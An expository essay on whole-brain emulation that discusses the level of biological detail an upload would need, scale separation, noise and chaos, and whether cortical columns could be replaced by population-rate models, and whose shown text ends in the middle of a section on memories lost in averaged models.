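# The level of detail needed for whole-brain emulation, and what it means for when and how suddenly uploads arrive

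## What it means to emulate a brain

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a particular brain in detail, build a model from the scan and run it on a computer, where it should behave essentially as the original would have. People often call this uploading, and an upload is a running emulation of a particular person's brain. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain to that standard.

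Researchers don't yet know how faithful the model has to be. It could in principle represent the brain as a set of connected regions, a network of cells or an enormous number of molecules. More detail makes the scan harder and requires a bigger computer, but less detail risks leaving out something the brain depends on.

Much of the groundwork comes from two reports. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap drawn up after a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology went through the obstacles. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons, Freeman, Shiu and Arkhipov, 2025) reassesses the field. The two are not fully independent, since the later report uses the roadmap's definitions and acknowledges Sandberg as an adviser. The 2025 report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide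 work directly on brain emulation.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's electrical signals. Kelly's *Neurons and Glia*, a Society for Neuroscience primer, describes the parts all neurons share. The cell body holds the nucleus and most of the machinery for making proteins. Dendrites branch out from it and collect signals from other neurons. A single axon carries the neuron's signal away, over a fraction of a centimetre in some cells and more than a metre in others. At a synapse, the junction between an axon ending and another cell, the axon releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that acts on the receiving cell.

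The signal in the axon is a short electrical pulse called an action potential, or spike. It depends on ion channels, proteins in the cell's membrane that open to let particular charged atoms through. At rest, the inside of a neuron sits at about −70 millivolts relative to the fluid outside. When a stimulus opens enough channels, the voltage swings to about +50 millivolts, according to Macmillan's textbook summary *Key Concepts of Section 22.1*, and the pulse travels down the axon. Woodruff's *What is a neuron?* explains that whether a neuron fires depends on the sum of the inputs to its dendrites. The level of detail an emulation needs depends a good deal on how simple that summing is.

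Besides neurons, the brain contains glia, cells that feed the neurons, insulate their axons and regulate the ions around them. Some glia also influence which new connections form, so a modeller cannot assume they are irrelevant.

Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of neurons in the human brain at 86 billion. About 69 billion of these are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron.

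The widely repeated figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four men's brains and calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study he found, of five elderly women, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty matters little for emulation, because a brain with a third fewer neurons needs a model about a third smaller, while a change in the level of detail can multiply the model's size many times over.

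A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as a large table in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. A plus or minus sign can mark whether those synapses excite or inhibit the receiving cell. Biologists have had such a map for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and they now have several for the fruit fly, including one of a male with about 166,000 neurons in its brain and nerve cord. In humans, the largest piece of tissue anyone has imaged finely enough to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Even a perfect connectome would omit a lot that a working model needs, such as the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell.

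### Emulation and simulation

The word emulation comes from computing, where it means making one machine reproduce the low-level workings of another, as when a laptop runs an old console's games. An emulation produces the same outputs as the original system by reproducing the causes inside it, at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation may match those outputs without reproducing the causes.

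Sandberg and Bostrom also give a strict definition. Suppose a system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the system if its outputs stay within some tolerance of the system's when both start in matching states and receive the same inputs. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as f under a one-to-one mapping between the system's states and the model's. This extra condition excludes a model whose G produces the right outputs even though its internal states change by a different rule.

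Taken literally, this definition would make it impossible to emulate a brain. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies no longer resemble each other, so no model could track a brain indefinitely. But a living brain keeps working despite constant noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than that noise. An upload could then act differently from the original person, as long as the person might have acted that way.

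Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and more training on the same text would not help.

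In September 2026, enthusiasts posted videos of a "fly brain" based on the new male fly connectome playing the rhythm game Beat Saber and running Doom. Mineault looked into how the demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration acknowledged that it had overlearned a single track and could not handle others. Several other projects had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, which made the fly's wiring more or less irrelevant to the result.

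People use "simulation" and "emulation" more loosely outside the technical reports, sometimes including the people who wrote those reports. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons says language models are not brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's. In the Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the same year, he calls them brain simulators "in a sense". By the definitions above, a language model can simulate a person but not emulate one.

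The two are harder to tell apart by experiment than to define. Quite different settings of a model's neurons and synapses can produce much the same activity, which neuroscientists call parameter degeneracy, so a model can match a set of recordings and still have the wrong settings. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that go beyond predicting activity, in which the model controls a simulated body and responds to deliberate disturbances.

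Which internal workings an emulation has to match depends on what one wants to preserve. Someone emulating an old computer reproduces the bits in its memory and what the processor does to them, and ignores the currents in the wires. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this shortcut can fail, because reproducing an analogue video effect may require modelling the electronics in detail. The right level of detail may also differ between parts of the same machine. Nobody designed the brain with a clean boundary between its logic and its wiring, so experiments have to establish how much detail a brain emulation needs.

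### Scanning, interpretation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three capabilities, the first of which is scanning. Technicians would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into pieces thin enough for a microscope and image every piece, keeping track of which fibres connect across each cut.

The next step, scan interpretation, turns the images into the parameters of a working model. Software has to correct distortions, fill in missing data, trace each neuron through the stack of images, find the synapses and sort the cells into types. It also has to estimate quantities that the images don't show directly, such as the strength of each synapse.

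The last capability is simulation, which here means running the model. It requires memory, processing speed and fast connections inside the computer. It also requires a simulated body and surroundings, because a brain with no senses or muscles has nothing to respond to.

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work differently, into recording the activity of living brains, mapping their structure after death, and building models that control a body. Recording is the new element, added because wiring alone does not reveal how fast or how strongly neurons respond. Modellers use recordings to set those parameters and later to check the result. This plan is sensible for small animals, but physical limits mean that no existing or foreseeable method can record every neuron in a human brain. The team accepts that emulating large brains will require inferring function from structure, which it calls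 an unsolved problem. The difficulty is therefore still in interpreting scans. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom listed reading function from images among the hardest steps to forecast, because few researchers worked on it and there was little outside demand for it.

### What would count as success

The roadmap also sets out success criteria at increasing levels. The lowest levels are collections of data: a parts list of everything in the brain at one size scale (1a), a complete three-dimensional scan (1b), and a database that combines them (2). None of these is an emulation. The remaining levels are as follows.

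| Criterion | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Functional brain emulation | Produce basic activity typical of the species | The model shows the slow electrical waves of deep sleep |
| 4. Species-generic brain emulation | Show the full range of behaviour and learning of the species | An emulated mouse learns a new maze about as well as living mice do |
| 5. Individual brain emulation | Resemble the original brain more than any other, and keep most of its memories and skills | An owner recognises an emulated dog as their own |
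| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | Fill a particular social role | An emulated accountant does the whole of the job, and old colleagues cannot tell the replies from the original's |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Have the kind of experience the original brain would have had | The emulation feels pain when it reports pain |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Be the same person, or a continuation of that person | Someone about to undergo scanning has reason to fear the emulation's future pain as their own |

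Sandberg and Bostrom focus mainly on criteria 1 to 5, because consciousness and identity raise philosophical questions that measurements may not settle. Different criteria may also require different levels of detail.

The difference between criteria 4 and 5 matters when interpreting predictions of "the first human brain emulation", because an upload has to meet at least criterion 5. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because their builders will almost certainly have to pool data from many individuals to get enough. A generic human emulation would not have any particular person's memories.

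### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain does not require a theory of how brains produce thought, and neuroscience has no accepted one. On their view, a modeller needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change one another's states. Knowing how a piece of cortex is put together and how it responds to signals does not require knowing why it is organised that way. Their example is rhythmic activity that keeps time across groups of neurons, which some researchers think binds separate features into a single concept. If such rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons will produce them, even if its builders do not know what the rhythms are for.

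People have already emulated a microprocessor from its wiring. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the 1970s chip design used in the Apple I and the Atari game console. Hobbyists had dissolved the casing of one such chip, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors. A simulator built from that wiring ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

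Jonas and Kording then applied standard neuroscience methods to the simulated chip, such as disabling its transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining few hundred affected only some of the games. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these results that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong. The simulated chip worked perfectly even though none of the analyses recovered the organisation that electrical engineering students learn.

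The argument from the chip assumes complete knowledge of the components. Engineers could copy the chip without a theory of how the whole works because its transistors are all of one type, with three terminals and behaviour that is known exactly. Neuroscientists do not have such knowledge of neurons. The human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, whose behaviour is partly random, and a comparable diversity of proteins at each synapse. Unlike transistors, neurons and synapses also change with experience over minutes to years, and neuroscientists would need to know the rules that govern those changes.

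Sandberg and Bostrom concede much of this, writing that brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Researchers need theories to recognise which data matter before they design a scan, and some grasp of higher-level phenomena to judge whether a model is behaving properly. How much they need to understand also depends on the level of detail they model. Modelling molecules lets them rely on well-established physics but takes more computing power, while replacing whole groups of neurons with a summary requires knowing what each group does. The remaining claim, that nobody has to explain intelligence in order to copy an intelligent brain, is still substantial. But it gives no assurance that the necessary knowledge of the parts will come easily, or on any particular schedule.

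The next questions are which level of detail is enough for an emulation to meet criterion 5 or better, and what the answer implies for timing. The level determines how fine the scan has to be, how much information scan interpretation must extract from it, and how large a computer the model needs. Uploads must wait for whichever of these takes longest to achieve, and which one comes last may also affect how suddenly uploads arrive. Emulated worms, flies and mice might precede the first upload by many years, or a single breakthrough might bring the human brain within reach soon after the mouse's.

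## Scale separation and the ladder of eleven levels

Every practical plan for emulating a brain leaves out some detail. For example, a model of neurons omits most of their molecules, and a model of molecules omits the motions of their electrons. These omissions do no harm if the larger parts behave the same way regardless of the details of the smaller ones, a condition called scale separation. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that it can arise when two aspects of a system differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed, so that the larger or slower one follows its own rules.

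Let x be the complete fine-grained state of a system, such as the position of every molecule in a brain, and let y = h(x) be a coarser summary, such as the voltage of each neuron. Scale separation holds at the coarser scale if some rule F predicts the next summary from the current one and the input I, so that y(t+1) = F(I, y(t)) to within a tolerance for every x that has the summary y(t). No such rule exists if two fine-grained states with the same summary and input lead to next summaries that differ by more than the tolerance allows. An emulation copies the rule by which a system's states change, so a modeller can emulate a brain only at a level where such a rule exists.

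A laser has scale separation. Physicists can use equations for its modes alone, the patterns of light it sustains, to predict how they grow and decay, without tracking how its atoms interact with the electromagnetic field. A digital computer has scale separation too, so an emulator of an old machine can ignore the currents in that machine's wires. A turbulent fluid lacks it among its eddies. Eddies of all sizes affect one another, and Sandberg and Bostrom say that nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small scale as well. But the fluid does have scale separation between its eddies and its molecules, since the standard equations of fluid flow leave out individual molecules. The brain could likewise lack scale separation over one range of sizes and have it at another.

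Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where scale separation might occur in the brain. A simple model of how a synapse passes on signals and changes its strength might replace the underlying chemistry, or concentrations of molecules might replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that modellers could treat cortical minicolumns, small groups of neighbouring neurons, as single units. They consider separation at the scale of atoms likely, but a model at that scale would need enormous computing power. They accept that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no scale separation.

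### What the argument assumes

The case for feasibility combines scale separation with three other assumptions. One is computability, meaning that a digital computer can in principle calculate everything the brain does that affects behaviour. This follows from the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute every function that a physical system can. The thesis puts no limit on how long the calculation would take.

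The remaining two assumptions are practical. Component tractability means that researchers can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to model them accurately. Simulation tractability means that someone could build a computer able to run the resulting model.

The argument for emulation depends on a single level meeting all of these conditions. Levels that meet only some of them are fairly easy to find. At the level of atoms, scale separation is likely and the basic mechanics are well understood, but a computer that could run the simulation might never be practical. Simulating brain regions would take trivial computing power, but nobody can write down what a region does.

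### When one neuron changes a decision

Some experiments appear to count against scale separation. In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond when a weak current stimulated their barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They then made one neuron at a time fire a short train of spikes. The rats responded more often in these trials than in trials with no stimulation, and on average the single neuron induced a response in 5% of trials. The effect varied greatly between cells, and it was stronger and more variable for neurons that were probably inhibitory than for those that were probably excitatory.

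A disturbance in one cell can therefore alter what an animal does. This is a problem for models that represent only a population's average activity, since the average barely changes when one neuron fires a few extra spikes. It is much less of a problem for models of individual neurons. The experimenters controlled only the cell's spikes, so a network of spiking neurons could in principle reproduce the effect without simulating any chemistry.

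Not every neuron is so influential. Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single cells in the part of the thalamus that handles whisker signals, and the rats responded no more often than in catch trials, which had no stimulation. *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance* (Borst and Houweling, 2018) linked an excitatory neuron's influence to how strongly it normally fires when something touches the whiskers. The paper suggests that the brain gives disproportionate weight to interneurons, which connect cells locally, and to responsive neurons in the deep layers. If so, an emulation could tolerate larger errors in some cells than in others.

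### Chaos and the brain's own noise

Chaos is a more general difficulty, because it prevents any model from tracking a brain indefinitely. In a chaotic system, a small initial error ε grows roughly as ε·e^(λt), where λ measures how quickly neighbouring states separate. The error reaches a tolerance δ after a time of about (1/λ) ln(δ/ε), so making the scan ten times more precise extends this time by ln(10)/λ, however precise the scan already was. Even a model of every atom would eventually diverge from the original brain, so chaos alone gives little reason to prefer a finer level to a coarser one.

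Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. In their notation, the brain's rule with a noise term n added is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) + n(t), and the error in the model's rule F has to be smaller than n.

There is some evidence that the noise is large. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, by London, Roth and colleagues, examined whether cortical networks amplify small perturbations, and concluded that the cortex is sensitive enough to be very noisy and probably carries information in how often neurons fire rather than in the exact timing of each spike. If so, an emulation would not have to get every spike right. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the 2007 workshop, said in a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser that the brain does a lot to make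 itself predictable, for example by firing spikes in bursts and using redundant groups of neurons, so that its regions can communicate reliably.

The reply could still fail, because model error and noise accumulate differently. Noise pushes a quantity up at one moment and down at the next, whereas a wrong parameter may push it the same way every time. If a quantity is the sum of its past changes, then after N steps independent noise of typical size σ adds up to about σ√N, while a constant error b adds up to bN. The constant error overtakes the noise after about (σ/b)² steps. If the error is a hundred times smaller than the noise, this takes 10,000 steps, or ten seconds at one step per millisecond.

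A neuron's voltage does not accumulate errors like this, because it keeps returning towards its resting value. A synapse's strength might, because it stores the effects of past activity. Averaging over many neurons cancels their independent noise, but not a mistake that the model makes in every neuron of the same type.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, uses medical evidence to identify the same weak point, the update rules by which synapses and neurons change with experience. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment signalling is robust. The update rules look more delicate, since benzodiazepines impair memory formation, common antidepressants alter emotional processing, and lack of sleep disrupts memory consolidation. An emulation with slightly wrong update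 rules might therefore start out coherent and gradually change, much as a person might under long-term medication.

This is inferred from pharmacology, and nobody has observed it in an emulation. It is also less damaging than it first appears, because people who take such drugs for years usually remain recognisable to those who know them. But the post also suggests that wrong rules could push an emulation into states no living brain can reach. The argument from noise is fairly convincing for seconds or minutes of activity but much weaker for months of learning.

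### Eleven levels of detail

John Fiala, another participant in the workshop, proposed a ladder of possible levels, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted. It runs from coarsest to finest, and most levels add something to the one before.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing in high-level terms, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Each brain area as a functional module, connected to others in a pattern common to the species |
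| 3 | Analog network population model | Populations of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Also the firing properties and firing state of neurons, and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and states of modulation, usually in compartment models |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites (the small molecules of metabolism) in each compartment |
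| 7 | Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together into larger complexes |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also where those complexes are, and the internal geometry of the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Also the positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

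Models lower in the table require less understanding but more computing power, and they also require different data. A molecular model needs the type and position of every molecule, which is an enormous number of simple facts. A level 1 model needs far fewer facts, but they are about the content of someone's mental processes, which no microscope can show.

The levels are less distinct than they look in the table, because a modeller can keep adding variables to a model neuron. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, assume that each component has about 10 to 1,000 state variables. A modelled cell with many more than that is in effect a model at a finer level, such as the proteome.

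### What the workshop participants expected

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, participants roughly agreed that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that levels 8 to 9 might be necessary for some elements, at least at first, although most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5.

Fiala thought capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4. He added that fully capturing how ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and changes in proteins contribute to the brain's computation would probably take level 6 or finer. Other participants put the minimum for an individual brain at level 5.

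The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thank only thirteen participants by name, some of them philosophers and economists, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are likely to think it possible. Koene told Muehlhauser that those involved broadly agree the resulting report was not really a roadmap. He complained that it concentrates on scanning structure and does not explicitly address system identification, which means working out a component's function from its inputs and outputs. He thinks the right level of detail depends on which signals one cares about.

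Koene expects a mixture of levels, though he calls this strictly a hunch. He thinks the timing and patterns of spikes may often be enough, and cites as evidence Ted Berger's work on a prosthetic hippocampus, a device meant to take over part of the brain's memory system. In some places an emulation might need more detail, such as the types of receptor at a synapse. He thinks researchers are less likely to need a map of every protein throughout a brain. They would instead study proteins thoroughly in representative samples and use the results to set parameters elsewhere. If he is right, how much of the brain needs the finest level matters more than the average level.

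The first emulation may also need a finer level than later ones. Its builders will have little experience and few working models for testing what they can leave out, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the builders may have to include details that later turn out to be unnecessary. When uploads arrive therefore depends on the coarsest level that builders can make work at the time, which may be finer than the coarsest level that would work in principle. Experiments on small animals could narrow this gap beforehand. Builders can add only so much detail as a precaution, because each added detail has parameters that someone must measure.

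### The minimal brain emulation

The 2025 report instead sets a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. Its companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, represent the diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons and run at the timescale of spikes. A point neuron has no shape and sums its inputs until the total reaches a threshold. For a "whole" brain, the model must include at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume.

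These requirements correspond roughly to level 4, the coarse end of the range that the workshop favoured. They do not include neuronal compartments, learning or neuromodulators (signalling chemicals that change how neurons and synapses respond). Zanichelli and colleagues describe this minimum as necessary but not sufficient, and they treat faithfulness separately, as a measure of how well the model's predictions match the biology. A point-neuron model of a fly could therefore qualify as an emulation even if its predictions were poor.

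Schons sets a stricter standard in his own essay. He writes that there is no official list of components, but he would require a wiring diagram, some types of non-neuronal cell, modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all of these. A claim to have emulated a brain could therefore refer to quite different achievements, depending on which components the claimant requires.

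### Mandelbaum's objection

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that wiring and spikes are enough. In *Everything and More* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2022), he asks whether copying someone's connectome would copy their psychology. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other modulators, which can change a neuron's basic firing pattern or silence an entire circuit. In the worm *C. elegans*, modulators affect every neuron and synapse. Hormones such as testosterone also influence behaviour, and drugs can quickly cause sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without altering the connectome.

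Mandelbaum thinks this evidence leaves two options. One is that the mind depends on how parts smaller than neurons, perhaps much smaller, are organised. Emulation then remains possible in principle, but each smaller scale requires more knowledge and data. If emulation required copying the brain molecule for molecule, he thinks it would be unfeasible even in the medium to long term.

The other option is a biological theory of consciousness, under which experience depends on the particular machinery of living brains, such as the way neurons convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Software would then lack experience, however detailed the emulation. The philosopher Ned Block supports this theory with an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. Without a cue, they can name only three or four letters. When a later cue picks out a row, they can name three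 or four letters from that row, whichever it is, which suggests that they saw all twelve. Block infers that people experience more than they can report, and that theories which define consciousness by availability for report are wrong. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory. He adds that wanting something may require feeling something, in which case uploads without feelings might have no motivation to act.

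The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, that discussions of emulation had for decades assumed that structure inside neurons would matter. He added that an emulation by definition behaves as the original brain would, so it could do the same work whether or not it felt anything. A former student of Mandelbaum's objected in the comments that Mandelbaum is talking about a copy of the connectome alone, which he expects to behave differently from the original. An energetic person's copy might be what Mandelbaum calls a "sickly sloth".

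Hanson is right that proponents did not rely on the connectome alone. Level 5 of Fiala's ladder includes states of modulation, level 6 adds concentrations of neurotransmitters, and both fall within the range the workshop favoured. The commenter is right about what Mandelbaum was attacking, but a listless copy of an energetic person would fail as an individual emulation on anyone's criteria. Mandelbaum's evidence shows that a model needs more than the wiring, but not how much more detail it needs. A chemical can be essential to the brain even if the position of each molecule doesn't matter, so a model might only need the chemical's concentration.

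### How to test whether a level is enough

Zanichelli and colleagues regard the necessary level of detail as a strictly empirical question. They propose a "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers would collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies, and then find out which of these details a faithful model needs.

Linssen and Koene describe how modellers already do something similar with single neurons. The modellers start with a model that divides one neuron into thousands of electrical compartments, merge some of the compartments, and compare the simpler model's responses with the original's. The error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and there is no established rule for how many are enough, so there may be no sharp boundary between a sufficient level and an insufficient one. But the noise argument suggests that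 a simplification is acceptable if it changes the neuron's responses by less than a living neuron's responses vary from trial to trial, provided the errors don't build up over time.

The same method could work for a small circuit or a whole small brain. Researchers would model it at the finest level their data allow, build coarser versions, and give every version the same inputs. Simple inputs might miss faults that complex ones would reveal, so the tests should also include disturbances, such as silencing a neuron or adding a drug. Researchers would also need to compare the models with the living animal, because a coarse model can agree perfectly with a detailed one that is wrong.

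Some errors come from the computation rather than from missing biological detail. A computer advances a model in small time steps, and halving the step typically doubles the work. It also stores each number with limited precision, commonly 64 bits, although some models use 8 or fewer. Testers would have to vary these settings separately to avoid attributing such errors to the level of detail.

Memory is a more demanding test. Linssen and Koene point out that if synapses store memories, reconstruction software that misses some synapses could erase or distort those memories, leaving the emulation with a form of amnesia. Researchers could train a fly to avoid a particular smell, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation avoids that smell without further training, while emulations of untrained flies do not. Repeating this at coarser levels would show the level at which the memory disappears.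 Researchers could test the update rules by teaching the emulation something new and checking whether it remembers days later.

The choice of animal affects how much the result means for humans. Koene told Muehlhauser that *C. elegans* is a poor guide, because its neurons generally don't spike and each of the 302 does a rather sophisticated job of its own, more like a human brain region than a human neuron. He prefers the fruit fly, which sees and walks on limbs as mammals do. But a fruit fly lives only weeks or months, so even a perfect result in flies would leave open what it takes to preserve a memory for fifty years.

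## Cortical columns and averaged populations of neurons

Two participants in the 2007 workshop poll hoped that an emulation could work without representing individual neurons. The most plausible such level is level 3 of Fiala's ladder, which represents populations of neurons by their average activity. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it needs about 10¹⁵ FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), much less than the finer levels. If this level were enough, uploads could arrive considerably sooner, because it needs less computing power and the scan might not have to show every synapse.

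The cortical column is the obvious population to average over. The cortex is a folded sheet about 2 millimetres thick, with six layers, and a column runs vertically through all of them. *Columnar connectome*, a review that draws mainly on primate vision, describes columns as less than a millimetre across. Each holds tens of thousands of neurons that share a preference, such as for lines at a particular angle, but are not identical. A minicolumn is a much thinner vertical band of perhaps a hundred neurons. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, give its radius as about 30 micrometres. A hypercolumn is a group of columns that together cover the whole range of a feature, such as every angle a line can have.

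### A rate equation

A population-rate model describes each population i by a single number r_i, the average rate at which its neurons fire. A common version is:

τ · dr_i/dt = −r_i + φ(Σ_j w_ij r_j + I_i)

The sum inside the brackets is the input from other populations. Each rate r_j is multiplied by w_ij, the average strength of the connections from population j to population i, which is negative if j inhibits i. I_i is input from outside the model, such as signals from the eyes. The function φ converts the total input into a firing rate. It is usually S-shaped, because neurons do not respond to very weak input and cannot fire faster than some maximum. The term −r_i makes the rate decay when input stops, and τ sets how fast the population reacts. If τ is 10 milliseconds and a silent population suddenly receives steady input that φ converts to 20 spikes per second, its rate reaches about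 13 spikes per second after 10 milliseconds and then approaches 20.

The equation applies φ to the average input, whereas real neurons each respond to their own input. Suppose each neuron fires only when its input exceeds 10, at a rate equal to the excess. If half the neurons in a population receive 20 and half receive nothing, the average input is 10 and the equation gives a rate of zero, but the true average rate is 5. A modeller can correct φ for this if the inputs always vary in the same way across the population, but no single φ will be right if the variation depends on what the brain is doing.

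### When a module could replace a column

A module could replace a column without changing how the rest of the brain behaves, even if its internal workings were completely different. It would have to connect to the same incoming and outgoing fibres, give the same outputs as the column for every possible sequence of inputs, change with experience as the column would have, and exchange any chemicals through which the column affects its neighbours.

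Nobody could build such a module just by recording what a column does. If 1,000 fibres enter the column and each is either active or silent at a given moment, there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible input patterns. The builder has to find some regularity that covers the unrecorded patterns. A population-rate model assumes a very strong one, namely that any two patterns of activity with the same average have the same effect on the average activity that follows. This is the scale-separation condition from before, with the average rate as the coarse summary.

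Evidence that the cortex carries information in firing rates does not establish this condition, because each neuron's own rate could still matter. Houweling and Brecht got rats to respond by stimulating a single neuron, which is direct evidence that individual cells sometimes matter.

### The repeating-unit hypothesis

In the mid-1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from single cells in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch, and found that cells above and below one another responded similarly. He later called the column an "elementary unit of organization", a phrase that *The life of the cortical column* traces through his writings. In the strong form of his hypothesis, the cortex consists of anatomically separate modules that all perform the same computation.

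If that were true, emulation would be much easier. Researchers could study one column exhaustively, write an efficient program that does the same job, and reuse it throughout the cortex. At 20,000 neurons per column, emulating the human cortex's 16 billion neurons would take about 800,000 copies. The scan would only have to determine how each copy connects to the others and how its settings differ.

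Johansson and Lansner built a model of this kind in *Towards cortex sized artificial neural systems* (2007), with minicolumns as the computing units, grouped into hypercolumns. At a hundred neurons per minicolumn, a human cortex would need about 160 million units. In an earlier paper, *Towards Cortex Sized Artificial Nervous Systems* (2004), they mapped the cortices of humans, macaques, cats, rats and mice onto the same kind of network and calculated what each would need to run in real time. They concluded that computation was the limit and that communication between the parts was less of a problem.

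In such a network, the units within a hypercolumn compete, so that their activities add up to one. The connection between units i and j has the weight log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)), where P_i and P_j are how often each unit is active and P_ij is how often both are active together. Two units that are active together four times as often as chance would predict get a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, and two unrelated units get zero. Given part of a stored pattern, the network tends to settle into the whole pattern. Units as coarse as minicolumns can therefore store memories, but a living brain may not keep its memories in a form that such a network could copy.

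### Does the column have a function?

Fifty years after Mountcastle's discovery, the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed the evidence and came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Some of their best evidence comes from comparing animals. Rats and squirrels have cells highly selective for the angle of a line, but these cells do not form columns. Many primates have columns in which one eye dominates, but about 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked them. Others had them in only part of the visual cortex and still saw normally.

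Haueis and Margulies add two problems that decades of better methods have not resolved. Many cortical areas are not columnar, including much of the auditory cortex, where maps of sound features often occupy only some of the layers. Columns also lack anatomical edges. Responses in the touch cortex change abruptly about every 500 micrometres, but stained tissue shows no boundary there. Minicolumns are also hard to separate from the surrounding tissue, since 90% of the synapses in one analysis connected to neurons more than 100 micrometres away. It is therefore unclear which cells and fibres a module should include if it is to replace a column.

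Bush and Mainen (2015), in *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network*, modelled one square millimetre of a cat's visual cortex and found that a columnar arrangement recognised noisy patterns faster and more accurately than a random one. Columns may therefore be useful to the animals that have them. But the model represents individual cells, and the benefit comes from how those cells connect, so the result is no evidence that a population average could replace them.

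A modeller could also average over groups other than columns. Some neuroscientists prefer the "canonical microcircuit", a typical pattern of connections between excitatory and inhibitory cell types in different layers, which has no fixed boundary in space. Horton and Adams's objections do little to weaken a rate model whose populations are these cell types, although nobody knows whether all mammals have the same circuit. Averaging over any group of neurons faces a separate objection.

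### Memories lost in the average

According to the leading account of memory, learning changes the strengths of particular synapses. Suppose one population contains neurons a1 and a2, and another contains b1 and b2. In Alice's brain a1 excites b1 and a2 excites b2, while in Bob's a1 excites b2 and a2 excites b1. If a1 responds to a certain face and the b neurons lead to different names, Alice and Bob will call the same person by different names. The average connection strength between the populations is the same in both brains, so a rate model cannot represent the difference. At the 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron estimated for the whole brain, a column of 20,000 neurons has tens or hundreds of millions of synapses, which the rate equation replaces with a few weights.

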